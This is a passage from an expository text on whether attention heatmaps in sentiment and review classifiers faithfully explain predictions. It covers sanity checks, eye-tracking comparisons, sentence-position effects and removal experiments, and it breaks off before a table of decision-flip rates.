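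A change in the prediction shows that padding has some effect, but not where the effect comes from. Padding in front of a text can also shift every word to a later position, which may affect the prediction even if the padding itself gets no attention weight. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested four models that match captions to images, putting copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of the captions. Matching got worse in all four, and a single copy caused a large drop in two of them. Lavoie and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards early positions. Their experiment doesn't completely isolate position, because the models also process the words in the added sentence.

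In models that process text strictly from left to right, padding after the text does not change the words' representations, because a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* notes that the change is exactly zero. But a classifier that predicts the label from the last position would then be using a padding token, so such models normally have padding before the text.

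### Randomising the parameters

Other sanity checks test the map as a whole. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two for saliency maps, which mark the pixels of an image that matter to a network's label. One of them, the parameter-randomisation test, replaces the trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help explain or debug that network.

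Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because it produced the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare it to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a trained network. They also found that looking at the maps was a poor way to judge the test. For two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the signed scores no longer correlated with the originals.

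These results don't carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The standard version failed on images but passed on a BERT sentiment classifier, where the similarity to the original scores fell to about zero. This is partly because the standard version multiplies by the input, which copies the image's outlines onto the map. Word embeddings have no such outlines, and the effect of the multiplication largely cancels out when the scores are summed over each word's embedding.

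In the attention classifier with one weight per word, the attention weights fail the first step of the test, which randomises the output layer. They don't depend on that layer's parameters θ, so replacing θ with random numbers leaves the heatmap identical. Reversing the sign of θ also leaves it identical, even though this turns every positive prediction into a negative one (leaving aside any constant in the output layer). Randomising all the parameters would almost certainly change the heatmap, because the attention weights depend on the encoder and on W, b and c.

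A map that passes this test depends on the model's parameters, but it may not show what the model uses to decide. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised a vision transformer in this way, found that its attention maps broke down, and correctly concluded that they are sensitive to the model's parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) went further and took a similar result as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a program that used the network's parameters to seed a random number generator, and coloured the words with the output, would also pass.

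Masked padding can also inflate the correlation between two attention maps. Two unrelated maps of the 20-word review are both zero at all 180 padding positions. If the standard deviation of the word weights equals their mean, the maps have a correlation of about 0.47 over all 200 positions but about zero over the 20 words. The comparison should therefore cover only the words. Similarly, when Lavoie and colleagues averaged by position, they divided the total at each position by the number of captions long enough to reach it.

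### Shuffling the labels

For their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the network again until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Since the shuffled labels have no connection with the images, the network's accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation of a scan is the same for both networks, it does not explain the link between scans and diagnoses.

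This test is well suited to the usual argument for attention, that the highlighted words look right. If a sentiment classifier trained on shuffled labels still highlights "terrible" and "love", then the highlighting doesn't come from the link between those words and the labels. It may come from a pretrained encoder, or from the fact that such words are rarer than "the" and "was". A pass shows that the weights depend on the labels, which is less than it may seem, because a network that has to memorise individual reviews probably needs unusual words to tell them apart. It also needs a baseline, since two networks trained on the true labels from different random starts won't produce identical maps either. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran this test on text and saw clearly different scores from integrated gradients, but they didn't test attention weights. (A related check by Wiegreffe and Pinter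 keeps the labels and compares learned weights with equal ones.)

### Planting a word that decides the label

Both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests show only whether a map changes, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. An experimenter can avoid this problem by building a task with a known answer. The experimenter invents two words, puts one of them at a random place in each review, and lets it alone determine the label. After training, the experimenter deletes the invented words and checks that accuracy falls to chance, which shows that the classifier relies on them. In the original reviews, the attention layer should put its largest weight on the invented word.

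*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version for images. Each image combined two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to predict the digit and another the shape. The saliency maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed, although guided backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test. The paper concludes that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the task and the data.

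In text, a failure means that the map points to the wrong word, and it can have two causes. The weights may be a poor guide to what the network uses, or the encoder may have copied the planted word into the hidden state next to it, so that the attention layer can classify perfectly with its weight on the neighbour. A pass shows that the weights can be used to identify a single decisive word, but it is little evidence about how the layer ranks the many weak, overlapping clues in ordinary reviews.

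The padding check can't test how attention ranks the real words, because the total on padding stays the same however the rest of the weight is divided. In "the plot was dull", for example, the padding would stay at zero even if "the" got 0.81 and "dull" got 0.04. Of these checks, only the planted word tests the ranking, and it tests only the top place. The padding check is still necessary, because if 31% of the weight is on padding, a map that colours only the words leaves that share out.

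## Which words get the weight in sentiment classifiers, and do readers choose the same ones?

Sentiment classifiers can give punctuation a large share of their attention, although published heatmaps suggest that most of the weight goes to opinion words, such as "stunning" and "terrible" in game reviews. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) added up attention weights by part of speech over whole test sets for classifiers with an LSTM encoder. Punctuation received 28.6% of the weight on Yelp reviews and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, although it made up only about 11% of the tokens in each.

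### Punctuation and adjectives

Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the hidden states summarise the text so far instead of representing individual words. Their LSTM reads only from left to right, so its hidden state at a full stop comes after the whole sentence and can serve as a summary of it. They measured how alike the hidden states are with a quantity called conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean hidden state h̄ of the text:

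conicity = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄)

The conicity of a set of vectors equals 1 if they all point in the same direction. On four sentiment datasets, the conicity of the classifiers' hidden states was between 0.50 and 0.69, compared with 0.08 to 0.25 for vectors with random directions. If the hidden states at "dull" and at the full stop after it are nearly the same, the classifier loses little by putting its weight on the full stop instead of on "dull".

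They then trained a second version of the network with a penalty on conicity. Punctuation's share of the attention fell to 3.1% on Yelp and 13.8% on Amazon, and adjectives received 49% more weight on average. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. So whether a heatmap highlights adjectives can depend on a training choice that hardly affects the predictions.

Computer science graduates compared the two networks' heatmaps for 200 Yelp reviews, and the majority preferred the second network's in 72.3% of cases. There is also some evidence that doesn't depend on readers' preferences. A separate program picked out small sets of words from which each classifier could still predict almost as accurately as from the full text. On Yelp, these words made up about a sixth of the text for both networks, but the first network gave them 44% of its weight and the second gave them 57%.

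### Negation and names

The evidence on negation comes mostly from pictures of single reviews. The grid in which Letarte and colleagues found "never" linked to "disappointed" shows one five-star Yelp review. Another shows a review that begins "horrible horrible horrible service", where each "horrible" gets more attention the closer it is to "service". In a third, "love" and each of three exclamation marks attend to "this". A comparison network without attention also predicted the right rating for all three reviews, so the pictures don't show that attention was needed to interpret these phrases. Counts over the test sets show that the weight stays close to the diagonal of the grid, between nearby words, which is as consistent with any other pairing of neighbouring words as it is with negation.

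Whether a classifier needs to put weight on "not" depends on the encoder. Without an encoder, each word has the same hidden state in every review, so attending to "not" can't reverse the effect of "good". With a recurrent encoder, the hidden state at "good" may already reflect the "not" before it, and the classifier can then handle the negation with almost no weight on "not".

Names can also receive high weights, even though they express no opinion. In *A Lexicon-Based Supervised Attention Model for Neural Sentiment Analysis*, Zou, Gui and colleagues (2018) show a sentence from a film review that calls Leonardo DiCaprio "charismatic". An ordinary attention layer gave more weight to his name than to the adjective. They attribute this to the name usually appearing in positive reviews, and they expect titles of well-regarded films to attract weight for the same reason. The explanation is reasonable,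 but it rests on one example. They don't count how often names receive high weights or test whether removing the name changes the prediction.

To fix this, they trained the attention weights to match a lexicon of sentiment words, and the weight moved to "charismatic". Accuracy on three review datasets rose by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The new map looks better because the training rewarded the network for highlighting sentiment words. It doesn't show that the classifier stopped using the name.

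### How training sets a word's attention score

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, offer an account of training that explains why a name can attract weight just as an adjective can. They mainly study a classifier without an encoder, in which a word's hidden state is simply its embedding e. With c as the context vector and θ as the parameters of the output layer, every word in the vocabulary then has two fixed numbers:

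attention score: a = (e · c) / λ

polarity score: s = e · θ

The scaling factor λ is a constant chosen before training. The polarity score is θ · h_t, which a heatmap does not show. The class score S of a review is the attention-weighted sum of its polarity scores.

An attention score, unlike an attention weight, doesn't depend on the other words in the review. Sun and Lu noticed the difference in the three-word text "is this progress". All three words had negative attention scores, but the weights add up to one, and "progress" got the largest because its score was the least negative. A neutral word can therefore get a high weight because the words around it score even lower.

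During training, the attention score of a word moves according to several terms. One of them adds up the following quantity over all the word's occurrences in the training set:

y β α (s − S)

Here y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, α is the word's attention weight in that review, and β is one minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. Reviews that the model already classifies correctly with confidence therefore have little effect. The difference s − S compares the word's polarity with that of the whole review.

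In the running example, "the plot was dull", the class score was −1.73. If the review is labeled negative, β is 0.15 and the other factors are as follows.

| Word | Attention weight α | Polarity score s | y α (s − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.04 | 0 | −0.07 |
| plot | 0.11 | −1 | −0.08 |
| was | 0.04 | 0 | −0.07 |
| dull | 0.81 | −2 | +0.22 |

Training raises the score of "dull" and lowers the other three. The score of "plot" falls even though the word is mildly negative, because it is less negative than the review as a whole. Sun and Lu treat this term as close to zero for neutral words. Under their formula, though, the term is negative for a neutral word in any correctly classified review. This strengthens their conclusion because it widens the gap between neutral words and words with strong polarity.

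Each positive review containing a word raises the word's polarity score, and each negative one lowers it, again in proportion to β and α. These effects roughly cancel for a word that is equally common in both. Words with similar embeddings also shift one another's scores in the same direction. The word's meaning plays no part, so an actor's name that occurs mostly in positive reviews will acquire a high polarity score, and with it a high attention score, just as "charismatic" does.

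To test the account, Sun and Lu measured each word's association with the labels as

γ = (f⁺ − f⁻) / (f⁺ + f⁻)

where f⁺ and f⁻ are its frequencies in positive and negative texts. They called a word positive if γ was above 0.5, which means it was more than three times as frequent in positive texts, and neutral if γ was between −0.1 and 0.1, with further conditions on the raw counts. With λ set to 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones on two film-review datasets and a set of newsgroup posts. Additive attention gave a similar pattern on one of the film-review datasets. This is much better evidence than a few heatmaps, although it leaves out all the words with intermediate values of γ.

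The pattern did not hold when λ was 100. On sentences from film reviews, positive words ended up with lower attention scores than neutral ones. Another term in the training update causes this. It depends on the dot product c · θ and becomes relatively more important as λ grows. If the dot product is negative, raising a word's polarity score tends to lower its attention score, so positive words lose attention as they become more positive, while negative words gain it. If the dot product is positive, negative words lose attention instead.

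Accuracy was 81.2%, only slightly below the 82.2% for λ = 10. Dividing by 100 had limited the attention scores to between about −0.05 and 0.10, so no word could get more than about 1.16 times the weight of another. The classifier was nearly averaging the polarity scores, whose range had roughly doubled. It still relied on positive words, even though a heatmap scaled to the largest weight would have shown them paler than neutral ones. Adding a penalty that kept c · θ small restored the expected ranking but didn't noticeably improve accuracy, so choosing the most accurate model won't necessarily produce the more readable heatmap.

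### Comparing attention with eye movements

Whether readers pick the same words is a separate question. Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016), in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*, collected annotations from crowd workers for such a comparison. Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, used eye-tracking recordings instead, which show how long people look at each word. They took these from two existing collections:

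- ZuCo has 400 sentences from film reviews, with positive, neutral and negative labels. Twelve people read them normally, without labelling them.
- ETSA-II has 392 sentences, including film reviews and Twitter posts, with positive and negative labels. Seven people read and labelled them.

For each word, both collections record the number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on it), the length of the first fixation, the total reading time, and that total minus the first fixation. Zhao and colleagues summed each measure across readers and scaled it to sum to one over the sentence, to compare it with attention weights. They took the weights from classifiers with additive attention and no encoder, trained on film-review sentences. They had found that adding an LSTM significantly changed the distribution of the weights, and they left out BERT because it splits words into pieces.

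Zhao and colleagues compared the model with the readers using five measures: rank correlation, Jensen-Shannon divergence, overlap between the top words, and the rates at which parts of speech and sentiment words appear among the top words. The correlation is hard to interpret because they took its absolute value for each sentence before averaging. If the model ranked a sentence's words in exactly the opposite order to the readers, that would count as perfect agreement. Random weights had an average absolute correlation of about 0.2 with the model's weights, which is what chance gives for 17-word sentences. They also say that the correlation between the model and the readers isn't strong.

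The model's four most heavily weighted words included about half of the readers' top four on ZuCo and about 40% on ETSA-II. Two random sets of four words from an 18-word sentence would overlap by 22% on average.

The next table covers the top three words in each sentence, with the readers' words ranked by total reading time. A value of 2 means that a word class was twice as common among the top three words as in the whole sentence. Random weights gave values between 0.90 and 1.16.

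| Word class | ZuCo: model | ZuCo: readers | ETSA-II: model | ETSA-II: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| Verbs | 1.41 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| Adjectives | 1.67 | 2.07 | 2.87 | 1.76 |
| Adverbs | 1.11 | 1.49 | 1.97 | 1.35 |

Models and readers both picked adjectives most often in every column, but they differ on adverbs. The ZuCo model picked adverbs no more often than random weights did, while the ETSA-II model picked them more often than the readers did. The two models differ from each other more than the two groups of readers do, possibly because only one model had to recognise neutral sentences. Negation words such as "not" and "never" count as adverbs, so the table doesn't separate them from words like "very". Contrast words such as "but" and "although" belong to none of the four classes.

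The results also varied by label. On ETSA-II, the model picked negative words in negative sentences and positive words in positive sentences more often than the readers did. On ZuCo, the readers picked out sentiment words better than the model in neutral and positive sentences.

### Why agreement with readers is not faithfulness

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attention can be explained "from the human-like perspective". Their comparison supports a claim about plausibility, because it uses the attention weights and the eye movements but not the classifier's output. Reversing the sign of θ would flip the predictions, as before, but leave the agreement with readers unchanged. The model has no encoder, so each weight belongs to a single word, which removes one common problem, but the comparison still leaves out the polarity scores.

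Readers can look at a word for a long time for reasons other than its sentiment. Zou and colleagues point out that people spend more time on difficult passages than on plain sentiment words like "good" and "bad". Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", in which both the model and the readers focus on "mesmerizing", which is also the longest word. Ranking the seven words by their number of letters, without using a classifier, gives a correlation of 0.93 with the number of fixations. Word length would therefore have been a harder baseline to beat than random weights.

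The weights were also of little use for spotting mistakes. Zhao and colleagues compared correct and incorrect predictions in each collection on six statistics of the weights, such as range and standard deviation. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, but they used a strict threshold of 0.001, so smaller differences may exist.

Eye movements may still be useful for training. When the same network also had to predict the number of fixations, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 65.9 to 68.7 on ZuCo and from 79.1 to 80.1 on ETSA-II. But we can't infer from these gains whether the original weights faithfully explained the predictions.

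### Finding a suspicious word

In 2026, Oktarian and colleagues still based their claim of better interpretability on two heatmaps. Their tests measured only how well the model classified reviews. It reached 83% accuracy on 4,843 reviews, slightly less than the 84% it would have scored by calling every review positive. It found 90% of the negative reviews, but only 49% of the reviews it called negative were negative. They didn't remove any highlighted words to see whether the predictions changed, or train a version without attention for comparison.

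Heatmaps could be most useful for the about 730 positive reviews that the model mislabelled as negative. If a game's title kept appearing among the highlighted words in these reviews, the developers would have something specific to investigate. The same applies to a film title or an actor's name in a film-review classifier.

We first compute γ for the name in the training data. A name that occurs in 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones has a γ of 0.8, well above Sun and Lu's threshold for a positive word, so the classifier could have learned the association. To test whether it did, we can replace only the name in a set of reviews with that of a little-known actor and compare the predicted probabilities. We can also insert the name into reviews that don't mention it. If the name consistently raises the probability of a positive label, the classifier is using the name, whatever attention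 weight it received.

For this purpose, a plausible map can be worse than an odd one. If the classifier did rely on DiCaprio's name, the map that highlighted it was more informative, and the map trained to highlight "charismatic" would hide the problem. A low weight on a name doesn't show that the classifier ignored it, either. In Sun and Lu's model with λ = 100, positive words had low attention scores but still drove the predictions.

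## Does heavy attention on concluding sentences mean that the model relies on them?

Reviewers often finish with a verdict, like the "Highly recommend" that closes Yang and colleagues' Yelp example, and heatmaps of review classifiers sometimes show heavy shading there. The shading may appear because the model based its decision on the verdict, but it could also appear because the last hidden state summarises the whole review, or because the model gives extra weight to whatever comes last.

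Heavy attention on concluding sentences is poorly documented. Researchers seem not to have published average attention by sentence position for a review classifier, so the evidence consists of examples, not all of which show the pattern. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) shows heatmaps from a network that learned to predict star ratings from 500,000 Yelp reviews. In one heatmap, much of the weight falls on "so much fun" and only a little on "highly recommend".

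Measuring the pattern would be easy, but it needs a baseline. The Yelp reviews that Serrano and Smith used have 7.0 sentences on average, and their IMDB film reviews have 16.2. With equal weights, the last sentence would get about 0.14 in a typical Yelp review and 0.06 in a typical film review. Short reviews would inflate a simple average, as they do for averages by word. It is safer to group reviews by number of sentences and compare the last sentence's weight with an equal share in each group. If the network has a single attention layer over words, the weights have to be summed within each sentence, and the baseline becomes the last sentence's share of the words.

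### Where reviewers put their verdicts

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that concluding sentences are more informative. Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, tested this on 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They cut each review down to its first N or last N sentences, for N from 1 to 40, and trained and tested classifiers on these extracts. The classifiers had no attention layer and used only which words occurred in a text, not their order. The last N sentences gave much better accuracy than the first N. Pang and Lee suggest that film reviewers tend to describe the plot first and finish with their opinion.

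But position was only a rough guide to usefulness. Pang and Lee also had a program pick the N sentences most likely to express an opinion, wherever they were in the review, and these generally did better than the last N. For one of the two classifiers, five such sentences were almost as good as the full review, although they contained only about 22% of its words. (The program had learned what opinions look like from snippets on the website Rotten Tomatoes, which tends to take them from the ends of reviews. It may therefore have had some preference for sentences that sound like conclusions.)

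Becker and Aharonson (2010), in *Last but Definitely not Least*, tested people instead of classifiers. They asked 35 people to read 16 Amazon reviews and guess how many stars each reviewer had given. Another 36 people guessed from only the last or the second sentence of each review. The guesses correlated with the reviewers' ratings at 0.79 for whole reviews, 0.76 for last sentences and 0.47 for second sentences.

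Becker and Aharonson conclude that automatic classifiers should concentrate on last sentences, which is a lot to infer from 16 reviews. They also use the second sentence to represent all the others except the first, which they left out because it often only introduces the product. None of the reviews had three stars, so the guesses were easier than they would be for a normal mix of ratings.

They contrast reviews with technical writing, citing a 1958 study of 200 paragraphs by Baxendale, which found the topic in the first sentence of 85% and the last sentence of 7%. Training the same network to label technical articles by topic would help test whether writers' habits explain the emphasis on conclusions. If they do, the network should put extra weight on the articles' opening sentences. If it still puts extra weight on the end, the network's design is a more likely cause.

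Both studies show that a classifier could benefit from using concluding sentences. They don't show that a classifier trained on whole reviews uses them, because Pang and Lee trained a separate classifier for each kind of extract.

### Human ratings of every sentence

Pappas and Popescu-Belis compared a model's sentence weights with people's judgments of how much each sentence contributes to a rating. They used 100 audiobook reviews from Audible, 20 for each star rating. Crowd workers saw a whole review with one sentence highlighted, along with the reviewer's rating of the story, the narrator's performance or the audiobook overall. They judged how well the sentence explained that rating by choosing one of five answers, from "not at all" to "very well". A sentence that only lists the main characters, for example, is about the story but doesn't explain why the reviewer liked or disliked it.

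The workers had to answer at least 70% of the test questions correctly. At least four of them judged each item, and the majority answer became the label. The dataset has 1,662 sentences and 7,121 judgments. That is about 4.3 judgments per sentence, too few for every sentence to have four judgments on each of the three aspects. Since 1,662 is three times 554, the total probably counts 554 sentences once for each aspect.

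The model has an attention layer over sentence vectors and learned from 50,000 other reviews and their star ratings, without labels for individual sentences. Pappas and Popescu-Belis compared its estimates with the human labels on the same five-step scale. The table gives the results for labels with a confidence of at least 0.8. The crowdsourcing platform calculates this confidence from the workers' reliability.

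| Aspect | Share of labels with confidence of at least 0.8 | Exact match with the model | Match within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 12% | over 60% | 71% |
| Story | 7% | 33% | 43% |
| Overall | 4% | 26% | 52% |

Random guessing would pick the correct label 20% of the time. It would come within one step of the correct label 40% of the time if that label is at either end of the scale, and 60% of the time otherwise, so 43% and 52% are within the range of guessing. Only the result for performance is clearly good, and it covers a small part of the data.

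Pappas and Popescu-Belis also replaced one randomly chosen worker's answer for each sentence with the model's answer, then measured how much the answers varied. For all three aspects, the model's answers left less variation than random ones. For story and overall quality, they also left less variation than replacing the least reliable worker's answer with the average. Pappas and Popescu-Belis conclude that the model is comparable to qualified human judges on these two aspects. But this test favours cautious answers, because a model that always answered "moderately" would also reduce the variation without identifying which sentences mattered.

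So the agreement between the model and people is positive but modest, and it concerns how plausible the weights are. The paper doesn't break down the labels or the weights by sentence position, though the dataset would allow it. Averaging the human labels by position would show whether audiobook reviewers put their verdicts last, and averaging the weights would show whether the model emphasises the end. This model would be a good one to check because, as described in the paper, it has no recurrent encoder passing information from one sentence to the next, so any extra weight on the last sentence would have to come from what that sentence contains.

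### What the last hidden state contains

In a recurrent classifier, the last hidden state can be informative even when the last sentence isn't. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) examines a GRU that has no attention layer and reads Yelp reviews from left to right. Its hidden state moves along an approximately straight line. Positive words push the state one way and negative words the other, so its position reflects the sentiment of the text so far and, after the last word, of the whole review.

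An attention layer on top of such a network could therefore put all its weight on the final full stop, and the prediction could still depend on the whole review. Mohankumar and colleagues suspected that their classifiers put heavy weight on punctuation for a similar reason.

A bidirectional encoder also reads the review from right to left, finishing at the beginning. In Yang and colleagues' hierarchical network, the hidden states of the first and last sentences can therefore each hold a summary of the whole document. Nothing in this architecture favours the last sentence over the first, so consistently heavier attention on the end would suggest that the cause is the content of the reviews or something the network learned from it.

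Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also found that their network gives the last words of a review extra influence. Each word's effect on the class score starts large and shrinks to a steady level over about 50 tokens, so the effects of words near the end haven't fully shrunk when the network makes its prediction. Opening words also get extra influence, because the network learned a starting state that works like the word "extremely".

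These effects made little difference to accuracy. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 padding tokens to the end of each review so that the effect of the last words could fade, test accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points, or 20 reviews out of about 40,000. Removing the boost for opening words lowered accuracy by 0.17 points.

They then added similar effects to a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores. Giving more influence to words near the beginning and end raised its accuracy from 93.57% to 94.37% on Yelp and from 89.47% to 89.60% on IMDB film reviews. On Yelp, letting words such as "not" and "extremely" change the effect of the words after them helped more than twice as much, raising accuracy to 95.40%. So some emphasis on the beginning and end is useful, but a classifier can do nearly as well without it.

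None of this emphasis comes from attention weights, since the GRU has no attention layer. In a network with one, the hidden states could still emphasise the end of the review without the heatmap showing it.

### Truncation and learned position

Preprocessing can also favour the end of a text. Serrano and Smith's IMDB reviews average 395 words. If the software kept only the last 200 tokens of each review, it would discard about half of a typical one, and the rest would get all the attention weight. A heatmap of the full text would then show an emphasis on the end that the model had not learned.

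A model can also learn from its training data to favour a particular position in the text. If most training reviews end with a verdict, a network that has information about word order can learn to give extra weight to the last position, whatever it contains. When a review opens with its verdict and ends with a remark about delivery, such a network will give the remark too much weight.

### Deleting, moving and shuffling sentences

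Changing the text and rerunning the whole network can help distinguish these explanations. The most direct test of whether the model relies on the last sentence is to delete it. If the class score changes much more than when we delete other sentences, the model was relying on the last one. If the last sentence has a third of the attention weight but deleting it hardly changes the score, its hidden state was probably summarising the rest of the review, or other sentences made the same point.

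Deleting the sentence doesn't show why it had a high weight. To find out, we can move the verdict to the front, put a neutral sentence last, or shuffle all the sentences. The table shows what to expect if there is only one cause.

| Cause of the high weight | Verdict moved to the front | Neutral sentence placed last | Average weight of the last position after shuffling | Prediction after moving the verdict |
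|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content of the verdict | keeps its high weight | gets a low weight | uniform share | about the same |
| A summary in the last hidden state | loses weight | gets a high weight | above the uniform share | about the same |
| A learned preference for the last position | loses weight | gets a high weight | above the uniform share | the verdict counts for less |

Shuffling the sentences gives the clearest baseline. Across all orders of a ten-sentence review, each sentence comes last a tenth of the time. If the weights depend only on content, the average weight on the last position will be exactly 0.10. Any excess must come from the position itself or from information the encoder has carried forward from earlier sentences.

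A test of whether sentence order matters should shuffle whole sentences, not individual words. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each review, accuracy fell by about 4 points, close to the level of a bag-of-words model. That drop reflects the loss of phrases such as "not bad", so it doesn't show whether sentence order mattered.

Here is an invented example of the relocation test. A positive review of a kettle has ten sentences, so the uniform share is 0.10. It begins with a neutral sentence, "I bought this in March", and ends with a verdict, "This is the best kettle I have owned". We record the weights, swap the two sentences and record the weights again.

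| Sentence | Weight when first | Weight when last |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Neutral sentence | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The verdict gets 2.5 times the uniform share of attention even when it comes first, so content affects attention. Position does too, since the neutral sentence gets 1.8 times the uniform share when it comes last but only 1.1 times when it comes first.

We can estimate the size of each effect by assuming that a sentence's attention score is the sum of a part for content and a part for position. Let c be the verdict's advantage over the neutral sentence because of its content, and p the advantage of being last over being first. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights equals the difference between their scores, so

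original order: c + p = ln(0.35 / 0.11) = 1.16

swapped order: c − p = ln(0.25 / 0.18) = 0.33

This gives c = 0.74 and p = 0.41. The verdict's content multiplies its weight relative to other sentences by about 2.1, and being last instead of first multiplies it by about 1.5. A heatmap of the original review shows only the combined effect.

The weights still don't measure how much the model relies on the verdict. Suppose the probability of a positive label is 92% in the original order, 91% after the swap and 78% without the verdict. The model would then be relying on the verdict, but the verdict's position would hardly matter. Although moving the verdict cut its weight from 0.35 to 0.25, the hidden state at the end probably still carries information about it. If the swap had lowered the probability to 83% instead, a preference for the last position would be a better explanation.

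A single review proves little, so we would repeat the test on several hundred. The moved sentences should sound natural in both places, which rules out ones that start with "Overall" or "All in all". We also need to check the length limit, because if the software keeps only the end of a long review, moving the verdict to the front may delete it.

When these tests leave the cause unclear, retraining can help. If a network retrained without an encoder or other information about word order still puts extra weight on conclusions, the cause is their content. Training the original network on reviews with shuffled sentences keeps it from learning that verdicts usually come last, so any remaining emphasis on the end probably comes from the encoder.

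### A relocation test on image captions

In 2026, Lavoie and colleagues ran a relocation test on image captions instead of reviews. They studied CLIP, a model that matches captions to images, and Long-CLIP, a version trained further on long captions. Long captions usually start with a one-sentence summary and then give details, so the most informative sentence comes first.

Swapping the first and fourth sentences of a caption lowered Long-CLIP's accuracy at picking the right image by 9.7 percentage points, and removing the summary lowered it by 17.1 points. Moving the summary therefore reduced accuracy more than half as much as deleting it, even though the swapped caption contained all the original information. The effect varies between models and datasets. In a separate test with captions of street scenes, swapping the first two sentences made almost no difference to how well the original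 CLIP retrieved images.

Lavoie and colleagues also looked at the pre-softmax attention scores that the last layer uses to build the vector for the whole caption. In the original captions, the scores fell from beginning to end. Either the summary's content or its position could have caused this, so they plotted the scores again after the swap. The earliest tokens still had much higher scores, although they now belonged to a different sentence. The scores also rose by about 0.2 between tokens 50 and 100, where the summary now was, which corresponds to about 22% more weight relative to other tokens. Both content and position therefore affected the scores, as in the kettle example.

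They then tested whether the training data had caused the preference for early text. They trained the model on the full captions and also on versions that left out the summary, put a random selection of the other sentences in random order, and added padding in front. The loss from swapping sentences fell from 9.7 to 3.5 points, and the attention scores became much more even across positions. This is good evidence that a model can learn a preference for a position from where the important sentences usually appear. Reviews that end with a verdict might teach a classifier to favour the end in the same way, but matching images to captions is a different task from judging sentiment, so the effect may not be as large.

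Another experiment by Lavoie and colleagues shows that equal weights can also mislead. CLIP normally takes its caption vector from a single token, which gathers information from the others through attention. The researchers trained a version of Long-CLIP that instead averages all the tokens, so every position has the same weight in the final step. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered this version's accuracy by 11.0 points, compared with 10.4 for the usual design. The preference for early text must therefore already have been present in the token vectors. Likewise, a review classifier could weight all sentences equally and still depend heavily on the concluding ones.

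## Does removing the most attended text change the decision?

Removing the most attended sentence usually doesn't change the decision. When Serrano and Smith did this, their hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders kept the same label 86 to 91% of the time. Many of those texts would have kept their label whichever sentence they lost, so this result is limited evidence against attention. Comparing attention weights with other ways of ranking the same sentences is more informative, and the attention weights often did worse.

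### Twenty-four classifiers

Serrano and Smith used four datasets. One consists of questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics. The other three consist of rated reviews from IMDB, which has ten possible ratings, and from Amazon and Yelp, which have five each. For each dataset they trained three hierarchical attention networks and three "flat" networks, which have a single attention layer over all the words. In each group, one network had a bidirectional recurrent encoder, one had a convolutional encoder and one had no encoder.

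Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so they removed sentences in the hierarchical networks and words in the flat ones. To remove an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the rest, without rerunning the encoder. They call this test the lowest standard of interpretability one might expect attention to meet, because it doesn't account for whatever the encoder did to the words beforehand.

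The networks were only moderately accurate, picking the correct IMDB rating from ten options 45 to 50% of the time. Serrano and Smith argue that this doesn't matter for their purpose, because an explanation can correctly describe how a network reached a wrong answer.

### Measuring the change

They measured the effect of a removal in two ways. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the output probabilities before the removal, p, and after it, q:

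JS(p, q) = ½ Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / m_k)

The sums run over the labels k, and m_k is the average of p_k and q_k. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, if no label has a nonzero probability in both sets.

The other measure is whether the most probable label changes, which Serrano and Smith call a decision flip. A removal that causes a larger divergence does not always change the label. If a removal lowers the probability of "positive" from 90% to 60%, the divergence is 0.063 and the label stays the same. If it lowers the probability from 55% to 45%, the label changes but the divergence is only 0.005.

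### Removing one item

For each text, Serrano and Smith removed the item with the highest weight, restored it, and removed another item chosen at random. In the vast majority of texts, removing the top item caused the larger divergence. In most of the exceptions, the two items had similar weights and the two divergences were nearly equal.

But a large gap in weight often had little effect on the output. Even when the top item had 0.4 more weight than the random one, many of the differences in divergence were near zero. These differences rose clearly only when one item had most of the weight.

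The table shows how often each removal flipped the decision in the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, as a percentage of test texts.

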